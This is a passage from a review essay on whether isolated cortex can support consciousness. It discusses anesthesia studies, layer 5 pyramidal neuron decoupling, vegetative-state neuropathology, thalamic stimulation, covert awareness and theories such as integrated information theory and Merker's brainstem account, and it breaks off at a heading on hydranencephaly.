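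The change can be abrupt. Medical Xpress (2023) describes an experiment in which monkeys heard one tone alone and another with a puff of air to the face. Under anesthesia, one part of the response was weaker in the auditory cortex and almost absent in higher areas. The researchers had expected a more gradual loss. An abstract presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes a similar change in 13 epilepsy patients, whose widespread response to rhythmic sounds shrank to a small area under propofol.

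Propofol can increase some activity in sensory cortex. In another experiment with monkeys, described by Neuroscience News, an unexpected sound produced more fast activity in a sensory area under propofol than during wakefulness. Yet the researchers could no longer identify the unexpected sounds from activity in the frontal cortex. They think propofol weakens slower rhythms that normally help inhibit the response in sensory cortex.

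These results support the argument in *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* that awareness depends more on frontal, parietal and temporal association areas than on primary sensory cortex. However, a person can lose a response in those areas while still conscious. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, note that propofol suppresses the response to a break in a long sound pattern at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. They suggest that losing the response outside the auditory cortex to a short-term change in sound may be a better sign of unconsciousness.

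Anesthesia may also alter the signals that reach the cortex. Gosselin, Bagur and Bathellier (2024), in *Massive perturbation of sound representations by anesthesia in the auditory brainstem*, recorded the same neurons during wakefulness and anesthesia in the cochlear nucleus, the first relay for sound in the brainstem. Anesthesia changed the responses of individual neurons so much that the researchers could not use patterns recorded during wakefulness to identify sounds under anesthesia. The neurons as a group still carried almost as much information about the sounds as they did during wakefulness. Higher areas might therefore fail partly because information reaches them in an unfamiliar form, even if the cortex itself can respond.

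### How anesthetics decouple layer 5 neurons

The loss of communication between cortical areas may begin inside individual neurons. A layer 5 pyramidal neuron has its cell body deep in the cortex, surrounded by short basal dendrites. A long apical dendrite rises from the cell body and branches near the surface. The basal dendrites receive much of the input that carries sensory information forward, while the apical branches receive feedback from other cortical areas and parts of the thalamus. A signal that begins in the apical branches must travel down the apical dendrite to make the neuron fire.

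In 2020, Suzuki and Larkum tested whether anesthesia interrupts this connection in living mice:

1. They made the neurons sensitive to light and used it to activate the upper branches of the apical dendrites, so that they did not have to rely on natural feedback.
2. In awake mice, activating these branches made the cell bodies fire strongly.
3. Under each of three anesthetics (urethane, isoflurane and ketamine), activating the branches no longer had this effect. The upper branches had become decoupled from the cell body.
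4. Silencing part of the thalamus also decoupled the neurons, and so did blocking certain receptors for glutamate or acetylcholine.

The part of the thalamus they silenced, the posteromedial nucleus, exchanges signals with the touch-related cortex rather than just relaying signals from the skin. *Thalamocortical feedback selectively controls pyramidal neuron excitability* suggests how input from this nucleus could keep the neurons coupled. Glutamate from the nucleus activates slow-acting receptors on the cortical neurons, which reduces the flow of potassium through the dendrites and lets electrical signals spread farther along them.

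Anesthesia can remove this support. *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting* reports that neurons in the same thalamic nucleus fired about 13 times a second during sedation and once a second under isoflurane. Isoflurane could therefore decouple cortical neurons by reducing thalamic firing.

Anesthetics also act on the cortex directly. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* reports that sevoflurane inhibits layer 5 neurons through Kv1.2 potassium channels. *Preferential effect of isoflurane on top-down vs. bottom-up pathways in sensory cortex* found that, in slices without a brainstem, isoflurane weakened feedback-related inputs much more than direct sensory input from the thalamus. The same loss of feedback can therefore come from fewer signals reaching the cortex, a direct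 effect on cortical neurons, or both.

Isolated cortex no longer receives input from the posteromedial nucleus or from subcortical sources of acetylcholine. If blocking either input is enough to decouple layer 5 neurons in an otherwise intact mouse, the neurons in a disconnected human hemisphere may be decoupled without any drug. This prediction is based on mice and assumes that the neurons do not adjust in the months after disconnection.

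Two other experiments in mice support the idea that the neurons change in this way. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports that anesthesia reduced activity in the dendrites of layer 5 neurons by more than activity in the same neurons' cell bodies would predict.

*General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports that several anesthetics made layer 5 neurons across large areas of mouse cortex fire together, but did not consistently synchronize any other type of cortical cell. The synchrony changed when the mice lost and regained consciousness. Activity at the cell bodies followed activity in the basal dendrites but not in the apical ones, which is consistent with the apical dendrites being decoupled from the cell bodies. A news release, IOB's *Roska group researchers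 find* (2022), adds that some cortical cells were more active under anesthesia than during wakefulness. Because so many of them fired together, their activity may have been less varied even as it increased.

Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, had already proposed that anesthetics affect consciousness by weakening the influence of the apical dendrites. Ketamine is a problem for this proposal. It was one of the drugs that decoupled the neurons in mice, yet people can have vivid dreams under it. If all experience required coupling, those dreams should not occur.

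The difference might be due to the doses or to xylazine, a sedative that experimenters often give animals with ketamine. In slices, this combination made the dendrites more excitable, while urethane and pentobarbital made them less so, so the effect depends heavily on the preparation. Decoupling might also cut people off from their surroundings without ending experience. The mouse experiments cannot distinguish this from unconsciousness, because mice cannot report dreams.

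### Reversing anesthesia at a single site

If the cortex only responded to signals from lower brain regions, stimulating it during anesthesia should not wake an animal. In 2018, Pal and colleagues tested this in rats that continued to breathe sevoflurane. They delivered noradrenaline or carbachol, a drug that acts like acetylcholine, to the prefrontal cortex or one of two parietal areas.

| Drug and site | Cortical EEG | Behaviour |
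|---|---|---|
| Carbachol, prefrontal cortex | More wake-like | Wake-like movements |
| Carbachol, parietal cortex | More wake-like | No recovery |
| Noradrenaline, prefrontal or parietal cortex | More wake-like | No recovery |

Chemical stimulation of a small part of the cortex can therefore help reverse anesthesia throughout an animal. But the prefrontal cortex has many connections with the arousal centres below it, so carbachol may have worked by making the prefrontal cortex activate them. To test this, researchers could block the descending fibres, which isolated cortex has lost, and see whether carbachol still woke the rats.

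Noradrenaline made the rats' EEG more wake-like without waking them, so a similar EEG change after drug treatment would be weak evidence of experience in isolated cortex.

In 2007, Alkire and colleagues reversed anesthesia from a different site, the central medial thalamus. They injected it with nicotine, which activates one class of acetylcholine receptor, in rats under sevoflurane, and the righting reflex returned. Blocking these receptors in the same place did not reduce the amount of sevoflurane needed for anesthesia. Stimulating the site can therefore help an animal wake, but sevoflurane does not seem to work mainly by removing this acetylcholine signal. The later experiments in which electrical stimulation of the thalamus roused anesthetized monkeys likewise do not show how the anesthetic caused unconsciousness.

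In both rat experiments, the researchers judged recovery mainly by movement. Rats with midbrain cuts can move without the forebrain, so movement does not prove that the cortex has recovered.

### Why anesthesia cannot isolate the cortex

In an early attempt to separate the sites where anesthetics act, Joseph Antognini's group gave goats' brains and spinal cords separate blood supplies so that they could anesthetize one without the other. Baron and Devor report that unconsciousness and memory loss came from the drug's action on the cortex, while limpness and loss of pain responses came from its action on the spinal cord. The experiment is good evidence that anesthesia has different effects in different places, but it cannot settle whether unconsciousness begins in the cortex, because it did not separate the cortex's blood supply from the brainstem's.

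Anesthetics also act directly on the thalamus. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, propofol at clinical concentrations made relay neurons in the mouse thalamus less likely to fire when they received a signal. In rats, the thalamus normally gives a sustained response to whisker movements, but high concentrations of isoflurane reduced it to a brief burst. Drugs applied inside the thalamus restored the longer response in most of the neurons, so isoflurane must have acted at least partly there.

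Ordinary anesthesia therefore changes the cortex and its inputs at the same time. Experiments with local drugs or lesions separate them only partly.

| Experiment | Cortex | Structures below it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anesthesia | Exposed to the drug | Exposed to the drug | Anesthesia |
| Pentobarbital injected into the MPTA | Almost free of the drug | One small site exposed | Anesthesia |
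| Ordinary doses after MPTA lesions | Exposed to the drug | Exposed, with the MPTA destroyed | Much weaker effect |
| Carbachol in the prefrontal cortex | Exposed, with one area stimulated | Exposed to the drug | Wake-like behaviour returns |
| Nicotine in the central thalamus | Exposed to the drug | Exposed, with one site stimulated | Righting reflex returns |

The injection into the MPTA comes closest to disturbing the structures beneath the cortex while leaving the cortex undrugged, but it does not imitate isolation. On Baron and Devor's account, effector neurons fire more and actively suppress the cortex, whereas isolated cortex receives no such signals. The results in injected rats show that signals from below can put a healthy cortex into a sleep-like state, but not what the cortex would do if all signals from below stopped.

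To test whether cortex can support experience by itself, researchers would have to use a drug to silence the brain below the cortex, including the thalamus and brainstem, while keeping the cortex drug-free and supplied with blood. The animal could not move or report during the experiment, but its cortex could reconnect with the rest of the brain when the drug wore off, unlike the disconnected cortex of a patient after hemispherotomy. If the animal later showed that it had learned something from direct stimulation of its cortex during the experiment, that would be evidence that the cortex had processed and stored information, but it would not prove that the animal had been conscious.

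Under propofol, the human cortex keeps its anatomical connections and its primary auditory area still responds to sounds, yet people given enough of the drug usually report no experience. If those reports are accurate, living cortex with normal wiring and some working sensory input is not sufficient for consciousness. The varied, widespread responses that PCI measures appear to matter more, and they persist under ketamine in people who dream while cut off from their surroundings. These people still have a thalamus and a brainstem, so their dreams do not show that the cortex could produce such responses, or any experience, without those structures.

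## What do the vegetative state and covert awareness add?

In the vegetative state, the brainstem keeps a patient awake for part of each day, but the patient shows no behaviour that an examiner can recognise as purposeful. Brainstem arousal is therefore not enough to produce the behavioural signs of awareness. It is harder to tell whether it is enough for awareness itself, because some of these patients follow commands with their brain activity alone. Autopsies also show that much of the cortex can survive the loss of its connections, so the condition partly resembles isolated cortex.

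### What autopsies found

Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when her heart stopped in 1975 after she took sedatives with alcohol. Her parents won a court case that allowed doctors to remove her ventilator, but she kept breathing and lived in a vegetative state for another nine years. In *Neuropathological Findings in the Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, Kinney, Korein and colleagues (1994) found the worst damage in the thalamus, not in the cortex as they had expected.

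Quinlan had lost many neurons in most of her intralaminar nuclei and in the thalamic nuclei that exchange signals with the association cortex. Her cortex had severe scars along the top of both hemispheres towards the back, and at the occipital poles, where visual processing in the cortex begins. Elsewhere it had some small scars but no obvious loss of neurons. The arousal centres of the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain had almost no damage. Kinney and colleagues concluded that the thalamus is critical for cognition and awareness but may be less essential for arousal, which agrees with the experiments on cats and rats without a thalamus.

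They did not think the thalamic damage was the only cause. The scars in the parietal cortex, for example, probably impaired attention. In a letter to the journal, *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, Havton, Ohara and colleagues objected that the examination had been entirely qualitative. Without cell counts, a moderate loss of cortical neurons could have escaped notice. Quinlan's brain weighed 835 grams instead of the usual 1,300 or so, and the cortex accounted for part of the shrinkage.

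Larger series show that her case was not unusual. Adams, Graham and Jennett (2000) examined the brains of 49 people who had died in a vegetative state, 35 of them after a head injury. Of those 35, 25 had the more severe grades of diffuse axonal injury, in which violent head movement tears axons throughout the white matter, and 28 had thalamic damage. Fernandez (2011) notes that these were the two most common abnormalities, ahead of damage from poor blood supply and damage to the brainstem. The other 14 patients, who had been deprived of oxygen or blood flow, most often had diffuse damage to the neocortex, severe damage to the thalamus and only minor changes in the brainstem.

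Some of the thalamic damage probably developed after the injury. Among the head-injured patients who survived for more than three months, 96% had thalamic damage, compared with 80% of the whole group. Thalamic neurons can die after they lose their axons or the cortex they project to, so a shrunken thalamus may be a result of disconnection as well as a cause of it.

Comparing vegetative patients with less severely affected ones helps to show which damage matters. *Neuropathology in vegetative and severely disabled patients after head injury* (2001) compared 35 vegetative patients with 30 who were severely disabled when they died. The disabled patients had more bruising of the cortex but less diffuse axonal injury (torn connections), and Fernandez adds that they had much less thalamic damage.

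Some vegetative patients have more brainstem damage than Quinlan did. *Neuropathology of prolonged unresponsive wakefulness syndrome after blunt head injury* (2013) reports brainstem lesions in 92% of 630 people who died after such injuries. Of the 100 who had had prolonged disorders of consciousness, the 67 who never recovered from coma or the vegetative state had lesions in the central part of the upper brainstem. The 33 who partly recovered had damage only towards its edges or in the front of the pons. Even a brainstem that looks normal may have lost cells. He et al. cite autopsies of people with fatal brain injuries who had 29% fewer noradrenaline neurons in the locus coeruleus and 17% fewer serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe. Arousal itself may therefore be weak in some vegetative patients, which makes them poorer examples of full wakefulness without awareness than Quinlan.

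### Why surviving cortex can stop working

*Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* describes three patterns of damage that can produce a vegetative state: damage to the cortex, to the white matter of both hemispheres, or to the thalamus. Only the first destroys the cortex. In the other two, cortical neurons may survive but lose much of the input that keeps them close to firing, and their networks can no longer exchange signals.

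Cortical slabs and slices produce slow waves when they lose their connections, and so does injured cortex in people. Colombo and colleagues cite recordings from awake patients whose injuries had cut both ascending and lateral connections, and the cortex around the damage produced sleep-like slow waves. They also report that the spectral exponent of the disconnected hemispheres in their own study was in the range typical of the vegetative state.

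Quinlan's EEG does not fit this pattern. While she was awake, it showed mainly fast, low-voltage activity, as in a healthy person with open eyes. Muscle activity may have contributed some of it, but if the recording is accurate, her cortex was not in a sleep-like state. She still gave no sign of awareness in ten years. Either a cortex with a wake-like EEG can fail to support awareness, or she had experiences that nobody could have detected at the time. In both cases, a fast EEG is poor evidence of whether a patient is aware. This also limits what researchers can conclude from cats whose forebrains regained a wake-like EEG after a midbrain cut.

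Magnetic stimulation reveals more than the resting EEG because it tests how the cortex responds. Casarotto and colleagues applied their PCI cutoff of 0.31 to 38 minimally conscious and 43 vegetative patients. Thirty-six of the minimally conscious patients scored above it. Most of the vegetative patients had low scores or no measurable response, but nine scored in the range of people who are awake or dreaming.

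Those nine patients behaved like the other 34, so the bedside examination could not have identified them. Casarotto and colleagues suggested that the nine might be conscious. A high score cannot confirm this, but it gives doctors a reason to reassess these patients.

In 2018, Rosanova and colleagues investigated why the other scores were low. They applied pulses to the cortex of 16 vegetative patients, 20 healthy people who were awake and eight who were asleep. In the patients and the sleepers, the pulse set off an initial response, and then fast activity dropped sharply, a sign that the neurons had fallen silent. This silence, called an OFF-period, never occurred in the healthy people who were awake. After it, activity was no longer consistently related to the pulse, so the pulse's effects had ended before they could involve many areas.

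The same thing happens in untreated slices of ferret cortex, where drugs that imitate arousal can largely prevent it. Low complexity in a patient may therefore come from living neurons that fall silent too easily, which is potentially reversible, rather than from dead ones. Neurons in an isolated hemisphere could fall silent just as easily, but no surviving pathway could restore arousal.

### The mesocircuit hypothesis

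Schiff (2009), in *Recovery of consciousness after brain injury*, proposed how scattered injuries can shut down tissue they have not destroyed. The explanation involves a loop between the frontal cortex, the central thalamus and two parts of the basal ganglia (the striatum and the internal segment of the globus pallidus). The description below of the links in this loop follows *Neural oscillations track recovery of consciousness in acute traumatic brain injury patients*.

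1. The frontal cortex and the thalamus send excitatory signals to medium spiny neurons, the main cells of the striatum. These cells fire only if they receive a great deal of such input and a good supply of dopamine.
2. A widespread injury kills or disconnects many neurons, so the input weakens. It need not disappear. Once it falls below what the medium spiny neurons require, they stop firing.
3. Medium spiny neurons normally inhibit the internal globus pallidus. When they fall silent, the pallidum becomes more active.
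4. The pallidum inhibits the central thalamus, which now sends less excitation to the cortex. The frontal cortex suffers most, because it receives the densest projections from this part of the thalamus.
5. The quieter cortex and thalamus excite the striatum even less, which frees the pallidum further.

The loop reinforces itself because it contains two inhibitory links in a row. When the striatum is less active, it inhibits the pallidum less, and the pallidum then inhibits the thalamus more. A partial loss of input can therefore nearly shut down the whole circuit. That would explain why strokes, head injuries and cardiac arrests can leave patients in a similar condition despite damaging different places, and why a few patients improve years later.

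Brain scans partly support the chain. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagal Nerve Stimulation and Disorders of Consciousness* describes brain-injured patients whose glucose use was higher than normal in the globus pallidus and lower than normal in the central thalamus, as the third and fourth links predict. *Deep brain stimulation and spinal cord stimulation for chronic disorders of consciousness* describes a much smaller study, with only three patients, in which surgeons recorded from individual thalamic neurons and found far fewer active ones in vegetative than in minimally conscious patients.

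Zolpidem is a sleeping pill, yet it wakes a small number of patients. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response* describes a patient who had long been minimally conscious but could speak, swallow and walk whenever doctors gave the drug. Energy use then rose in the frontal lobes, striatum and thalamus on both sides of the brain. According to one hypothesis in *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, zolpidem has this effect because it suppresses the internal globus pallidus, which otherwise inhibits the thalamus.

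Zolpidem could also work through a different route. Zheng, Reggente and Monti (2023), in *Arousal Regulation by the External Globus Pallidus*, argue that the circuit also includes the neighbouring external segment, because it connects directly with the prefrontal cortex and with the inhibitory shell around the thalamus. The drug's effect shows that some patients have a working network that is being suppressed, but not which cells suppress it.

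Dopamine should also help if the second link is right. *Parkinsonism associated with prolonged unresponsive wakefulness syndrome after blunt head injury* (Jellinger, 2025) describes 15 patients with both conditions. After treatment with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, four improved almost completely in one or both conditions, and the other 11 improved less. The study had no untreated group and included only patients who had recovered to some extent. Because levodopa also relieves the stiffness and slowness of parkinsonism, a patient who starts to respond may have gained awareness or only the ability to move.

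The hypothesis applies to brains in which the loop is damaged but still connected. Quinlan had lost much of her central thalamus, so releasing it from inhibition would have done little. A complete hemispherotomy removes the disconnected cortex from the loop, and neither zolpidem nor dopamine could restore its thalamic input.

### Stimulating the thalamus in patients

If the central thalamus is intact but inhibited, an electrode might excite it directly. In 2007, Schiff and colleagues reported the best-known attempt, in a 38-year-old man who had been minimally conscious for six years after a head injury. Surgeons placed electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides. During a six-month phase of the trial, the researchers alternated periods with the current on and off, and neither the examiners nor the family knew which was which. With the current on, the man responded more often, controlled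 his limbs better and ate more by mouth.

The alternating design makes spontaneous recovery an unlikely explanation, because it would not have come and gone with the current. However, the man already showed signs of awareness before the operation, so the stimulation made him more responsive and perhaps more aware, but did not create awareness from none. He was also a promising candidate. *Can she hear me?* describes earlier scans of minimally conscious patients, which showed that spoken language could activate their cortical networks much as it does in healthy people.

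Later results were mixed. In 2018, Chudy and colleagues reported on 14 vegetative or minimally conscious patients, chosen partly because tests showed that signals still reached the cortex. Four improved, of whom three had been minimally conscious and one vegetative. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have improved anyway. In 2023, Schiff's group tested central thalamic stimulation in people who had regained consciousness after a head injury but still had trouble concentrating. All five who completed the treatment phase became faster at a test of attention and mental flexibility. This supports a role for the central thalamus in mental performance, but because the participants were already conscious, it provides no evidence about how awareness returns.

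*Deep brain stimulation and spinal cord stimulation for chronic disorders of consciousness* describes stimulation as a way to reactivate a frontal and parietal network that is "partially preserved but functionally silent". The treatment thus depends on living cortex and on fibres that can carry signals to it from the thalamus, so its success cannot show that the thalamus alone produces awareness. When the treatment fails, the fibres or the cortex may have been too badly damaged, so the thalamus could still matter.

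### Patients who follow commands only in the scanner

Examiners have traditionally treated movement as the sign that a patient understands. They can also ask the patient to imagine playing tennis, or opening and closing a hand, and look for the brain activity that healthy people produce when they imagine the same thing. The activity has to appear on instruction and last for many seconds, which is hard to explain unless the patient understood the request and chose to comply.

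Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled fMRI and EEG tests of command-following in 353 adults from six centres. At the bedside, 241 of the adults did not obey any command, but 60 of these (25%) followed commands in an fMRI or EEG test. Some of these patients had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, and doctors classed them as "minimally conscious minus". The rest were in a coma or a vegetative state.

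| Patients who obeyed no command at the bedside | Number tested | Followed commands in fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious minus | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Traumatic brain injury | 108 | 39 (36%) |
| Cardiac arrest or lack of oxygen | 45 | 4 (9%) |
| Tested with fMRI only | 61 | 11 (18%) |
| Tested with EEG only | 101 | 13 (13%) |
| Tested with both | 79 | 36 (46%) |

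The difference between the causes of injury is consistent with the autopsies. A lack of oxygen often destroys neurons throughout the cortex, whereas a blow to the head tends to tear connections and leave more of the cortex alive. But the patients with covert awareness were also younger than the others, and Bodien and colleagues did not separate the effect of age from that of the cause of injury.

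The overall share is higher than in earlier work. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports covert awareness in 10% of vegetative patients in the first large study, and later estimates ranged from 10 to 20%. The newer figure is not a fully independent confirmation, because two-thirds of the 353 participants had already taken part in earlier studies. It also doesn't establish how common covert awareness is in general, because the chronic patients had all survived and reached a specialised centre, and the rate varied from 2% at one site to 45% at another.

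The tests miss many people who can understand. Among 112 patients who visibly obeyed commands or spoke intelligibly, only 43 passed. Even some healthy volunteers fail. To see what a negative result is worth, suppose that a doctor puts the probability that a patient is aware at p, that the test detects a share s of aware patients, and that it never gives a false positive. After a negative result, the probability is

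P(aware | negative) = p(1 − s) / (1 − p·s).

If covertly aware patients pass the test as often as responsive patients do (38%), a doctor who put the probability of covert awareness at 30% before a failed test should still put it at about 21% afterward. Their true pass rate is unknown, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a failed test can be weak evidence against awareness.

Positive results are more informative, but they can still be wrong. Each centre used strict statistical thresholds to avoid mistaking noise for a response, yet fMRI and EEG results agreed poorly on which patients responded. Bodien and colleagues attribute this to fluctuating awareness or to differences in what the two methods measure. They also think the high rate among patients who had both tests, 46%, suggests that using two methods detects more cases. But a second test also adds another chance of a false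 positive, so 25% probably remains the best estimate.

A patient's brain can also respond to speech without the patient following commands. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts such patients in a separate category, because processing language does not by itself show that someone hears it consciously. The evidence for awareness in the 60 patients is stronger because they appear to have done what the researchers asked.

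Unresponsiveness can also have more ordinary causes. *Unexpected emergence from the vegetative state* describes a 27-year-old man whose physician called him vegetative after a car accident, although he followed objects with his eyes. When he got worse, the nursing home stopped his therapy, and researchers who examined him saw only reflexes. Eight months after the accident, a scan requested by his family showed fluid building up in his brain, and surgeons drained it. He could follow commands at 12 months and communicate at 16, and three years later he was living in a supervised apartment, eating and getting around on his own.

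### How far this weakens the evidence from coma and midbrain cuts

Covert awareness, such as a patient imagining playing tennis without any outward sign, is compatible with the main result of the brainstem studies, that damage to the upper pons can abolish wakefulness. But it weakens the further inference that comatose patients have no experiences, especially for those who died and could never describe the coma.

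Bodien and colleagues combined coma and the vegetative state in one category, so their 28 positive cases do not show how often comatose patients follow commands. Many of the patients were also tested months after their injury, by which time most coma survivors have opened their eyes. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the label "unaware" for patients who are awake than for those in a coma.

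The command test would not work on an animal whose midbrain has been cut, even a trained one, because the cut severs the pathways for hearing and touch as well as those for movement. The EEG remains the main evidence, and Angelman syndrome and Quinlan's case show that it can wrongly suggest either consciousness or its absence.

The cortex of patients who pass the command test is not isolated, because they must hear a spoken request to obey it, and sound reaches the cortex through the brainstem and thalamus. These patients can no longer turn awareness into movement, but they have kept enough of the ascending pathways to understand a sentence.

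## Do subcortical structures enable consciousness or form part of it?

Nobody has found clear signs of consciousness in cortex that has lost its subcortical connections. Perhaps subcortical structures only keep the cortex in a state in which it can produce experience. If so, a drug or an electrical device might be able to replace them, and isolated cortex could in principle be conscious. But activity in those structures may itself be part of experience, in which case waking the cortex artificially would not be enough to make it conscious.

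### Enabling conditions and constituents

An enabling condition must hold for something to happen but is not part of it, whereas a constituent is part of it. When a string quartet plays at night, the hall lights are an enabling condition because the players need them to read their music. The cello part is a constituent of the music. If the music stops, someone listening outside cannot tell whether the lights have gone out or the cellist has fainted.

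When a brainstem lesion makes a patient unresponsive, the cortex usually changes to slow waves at the same time. This would happen whether the brainstem enables consciousness or forms part of it. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only if something keeps the cortex in its waking state after the brainstem's input is gone.

| Situation | If the brainstem only enables consciousness | If the brainstem is a constituent |
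|---|---|---|
| Brainstem input present, cortex in a waking state | Conscious | Conscious |
| Input lost, cortex in slow waves | Unconscious | Unconscious |
| Input lost, a substitute keeps the cortex in a waking state | Conscious | Unconscious, or conscious in a different way |

Bayne and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a forest fire. Lightning may start one, but a cigarette could have started it instead, and neither is part of the fire. They add that something can be part of consciousness without determining what a person experiences. Subcortical activity might contribute equally to seeing red, hearing a bell and feeling cold. It would then help explain why a person has any experience at all, but not why they see red in particular.

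The answer may also differ between structures. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem's activating systems and the midline thalamus might only enable consciousness, because they adjust how excitable cortical neurons are. The higher-order thalamic nuclei, which link cortical areas, might form part of consciousness. So might the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the insula that is connected to much of the cortex.

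Snider and colleagues found a possible link between the claustrum and the brainstem in their study of head-injured veterans. They mapped the regions where activity falls as activity in the dorsal brainstem rises, and the effect was strongest in the claustrum on both sides. The map came from scans of healthy people, so it does not show that damage to the claustrum made any of the veterans unconscious. Even if it did, we still would not know whether the claustrum enables consciousness or forms part of it.

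### The case for the cortex

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, quoted in Mark Solms's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, calls the deep nuclei of the brainstem "enablers" of consciousness and not "content-providers". His reason is that damage to a particular cortical area can remove one kind of content, such as colour or the ability to recognise faces, and leave the rest of experience intact, whereas damage to the upper brainstem usually removes all experience at once.

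Other evidence ties the contents of consciousness to the cortex. Bayne and colleagues note that people who lose their sight later in life can still have visual dreams, mental images and vivid hallucinations, so visual experience does not need working eyes. Electrical stimulation of the cortex can also make people see, hear or feel something without any signal passing through the usual sensory pathways. The eyes and sensory nerves therefore seem to cause sensations, while the cortex is a better candidate for what those sensations consist in.

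This is strong evidence about the contents of consciousness, but it doesn't rule out a subcortical contribution. The stimulated patients still had a brainstem and thalamus, and the current could have changed activity there too. If subcortical activity contributes the same thing to every experience, no cortical lesion would reveal it.

Many of Penfield's contemporaries compared the brainstem's arousal system to janitors who heat a university's classrooms. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* calls it a fallacy to treat the system merely as an "energizer" of the cortex. The system has several pathways with different transmitters, so the janitor comparison is too simple. But this variety does not make the pathways part of consciousness, because each could still only enable it.

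### Integrated information theory and silent cortex

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which Koch has defended, gives a reason why cortex might be enough for consciousness. According to the theory, consciousness consists in a system's power to affect itself. A system has more of this power if its present state gives more information about its own past and future than its parts would separately. The amount is written Φ (phi).

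On this theory, consciousness depends on how neurons are able to affect one another, even if they are not firing at the time. Tononi and Koch therefore accept the surprising consequence that a cortex whose neurons were ready to respond but nearly silent could be conscious, perhaps of nothing in particular. If a drug made the same neurons unable to fire, experience would end, although a recording might look the same in both cases.

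A network of two units shows why. This is a simplified illustration and does not calculate Φ itself. Suppose that at each step each unit copies what the other did one step earlier, and that all four past combinations of "on" and "off" were equally likely. The amount that the present state reveals about the past is

I = log₂(4 / k),

where k is the number of past combinations that could have led to the present one.

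| Network | Present state | Possible pasts (k) | Information about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent but able to respond | Both off | 1 | 2 bits |
| Blocked by a drug | Both off | 4 | 0 bits |
| Up-state: activity in either unit switches on both | Both on | 3 | 0.42 bits |
| Down-state: fatigue forces both off | Both off | 4 | 0 bits |

In the silent network, both units are off now only if both were off before, so silence is informative. Neither unit copies its own state, so a unit's present state carries no information about its own past. The two bits of information exist only in the pair, which is roughly what the theory means by integration.

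The lower half of the table imitates slow waves. Different starting points lead to the same burst, and fatigue then produces the same silence. Real cortex behaves similarly. In untreated slices, an electric pulse sets off an up-state much like any other, and in vegetative patients an OFF-period cuts short the response to a magnetic pulse. Slow-wave cortex is quiet because its neurons have become less able to respond in different ways, so it is not the silent cortex that Tononi and Koch have in mind.

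In integrated information theory, neuromodulators from the brainstem are probably enabling conditions, because they keep cortical neurons responsive. The theory defines the conscious system as whichever set of elements has the highest Φ, so it does not exclude the thalamus or any other structure in advance. Cells that exchange signals with the cortex quickly and specifically could belong to that set.

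The prediction about silent cortex is very hard to test. A person could not report the experience while it lasted, because speaking requires cortical activity, and without that activity they might form no memory to report later. Researchers also cannot calculate Φ for anything as large as a human cortex. PCI draws on similar ideas, but a high score would not show that the theory is right about what consciousness is.

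Other theories that place consciousness mainly in the cortex set different conditions. Bayne and colleagues explain that global workspace theories require a sudden, widespread burst of activity involving both frontal and parietal circuits, or something that serves the same function. Three of the Milan children kept a connected frontal lobe, so on such a theory their isolated lobes probably could not be conscious, even if a drug woke them. Integrated information theory would allow those lobes to be conscious, to a degree that depends on their Φ.

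### The case for the brainstem

Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper proposed in the 1950s that consciousness depends on a central system in the upper brainstem that coordinates both hemispheres. They based this partly on about 750 epilepsy operations under local anesthesia, in which they talked with patients while removing pieces of cortex. Removing even large areas never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Each patient kept much of their cortex, so the operations show that none of the removed pieces was essential, but they do not show that a person can be conscious without any cortex.

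Penfield and Jasper's other evidence came from absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and later remembers nothing of the seizure. The abnormal waves begin in both hemispheres at once, and Penfield and Jasper never managed to trigger the full pattern by stimulating the cortex. This suggested a source in the middle of the brain. Later researchers found that these seizures can begin in the cortex, although deeper structures also take part.

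Penfield and Jasper did not think their central system could work without the cortex. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argued that it can. He uses "brainstem" broadly, to include the hypothalamus and other tissue around the base of the thalamus, and groups most of the thalamus with the cortex. His argument concerns the simplest kind of experience, such as a bare sensation or feeling, which does not require thoughts about oneself.

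On his account, an animal must constantly settle what to approach or avoid, what movement to make and which need is most urgent. Three midbrain structures bring the answers together:

- The superior colliculus selects a target in the space around the animal.
- The substantia nigra passes on the basal ganglia's choice of action.
- The periaqueductal gray, which surrounds a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, adds motives such as pain and fear.

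Merker proposes that these structures share a map of the body and its surroundings, seen from a single point of view. He thinks this arrangement makes a system conscious, however crude its contents. The cortex then adds detail, such as recognisable objects in a three-dimensional scene.

His behavioural evidence comes from animals without a cortex. Rats that have lost the whole neocortex can walk, climb, swim, groom, play and defend themselves, and they do as well as normal rats on some learning tests. Female rats that lost it soon after birth can raise pups. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can find their way by sight and touch and learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze. Electrical stimulation points to the same region, because current in the midbrain or hypothalamus tends to produce complete, natural-looking behaviour, such as an attack or an escape, while current higher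 or lower in the brain more often produces only fragments of it.

### Children with hydranencephaly

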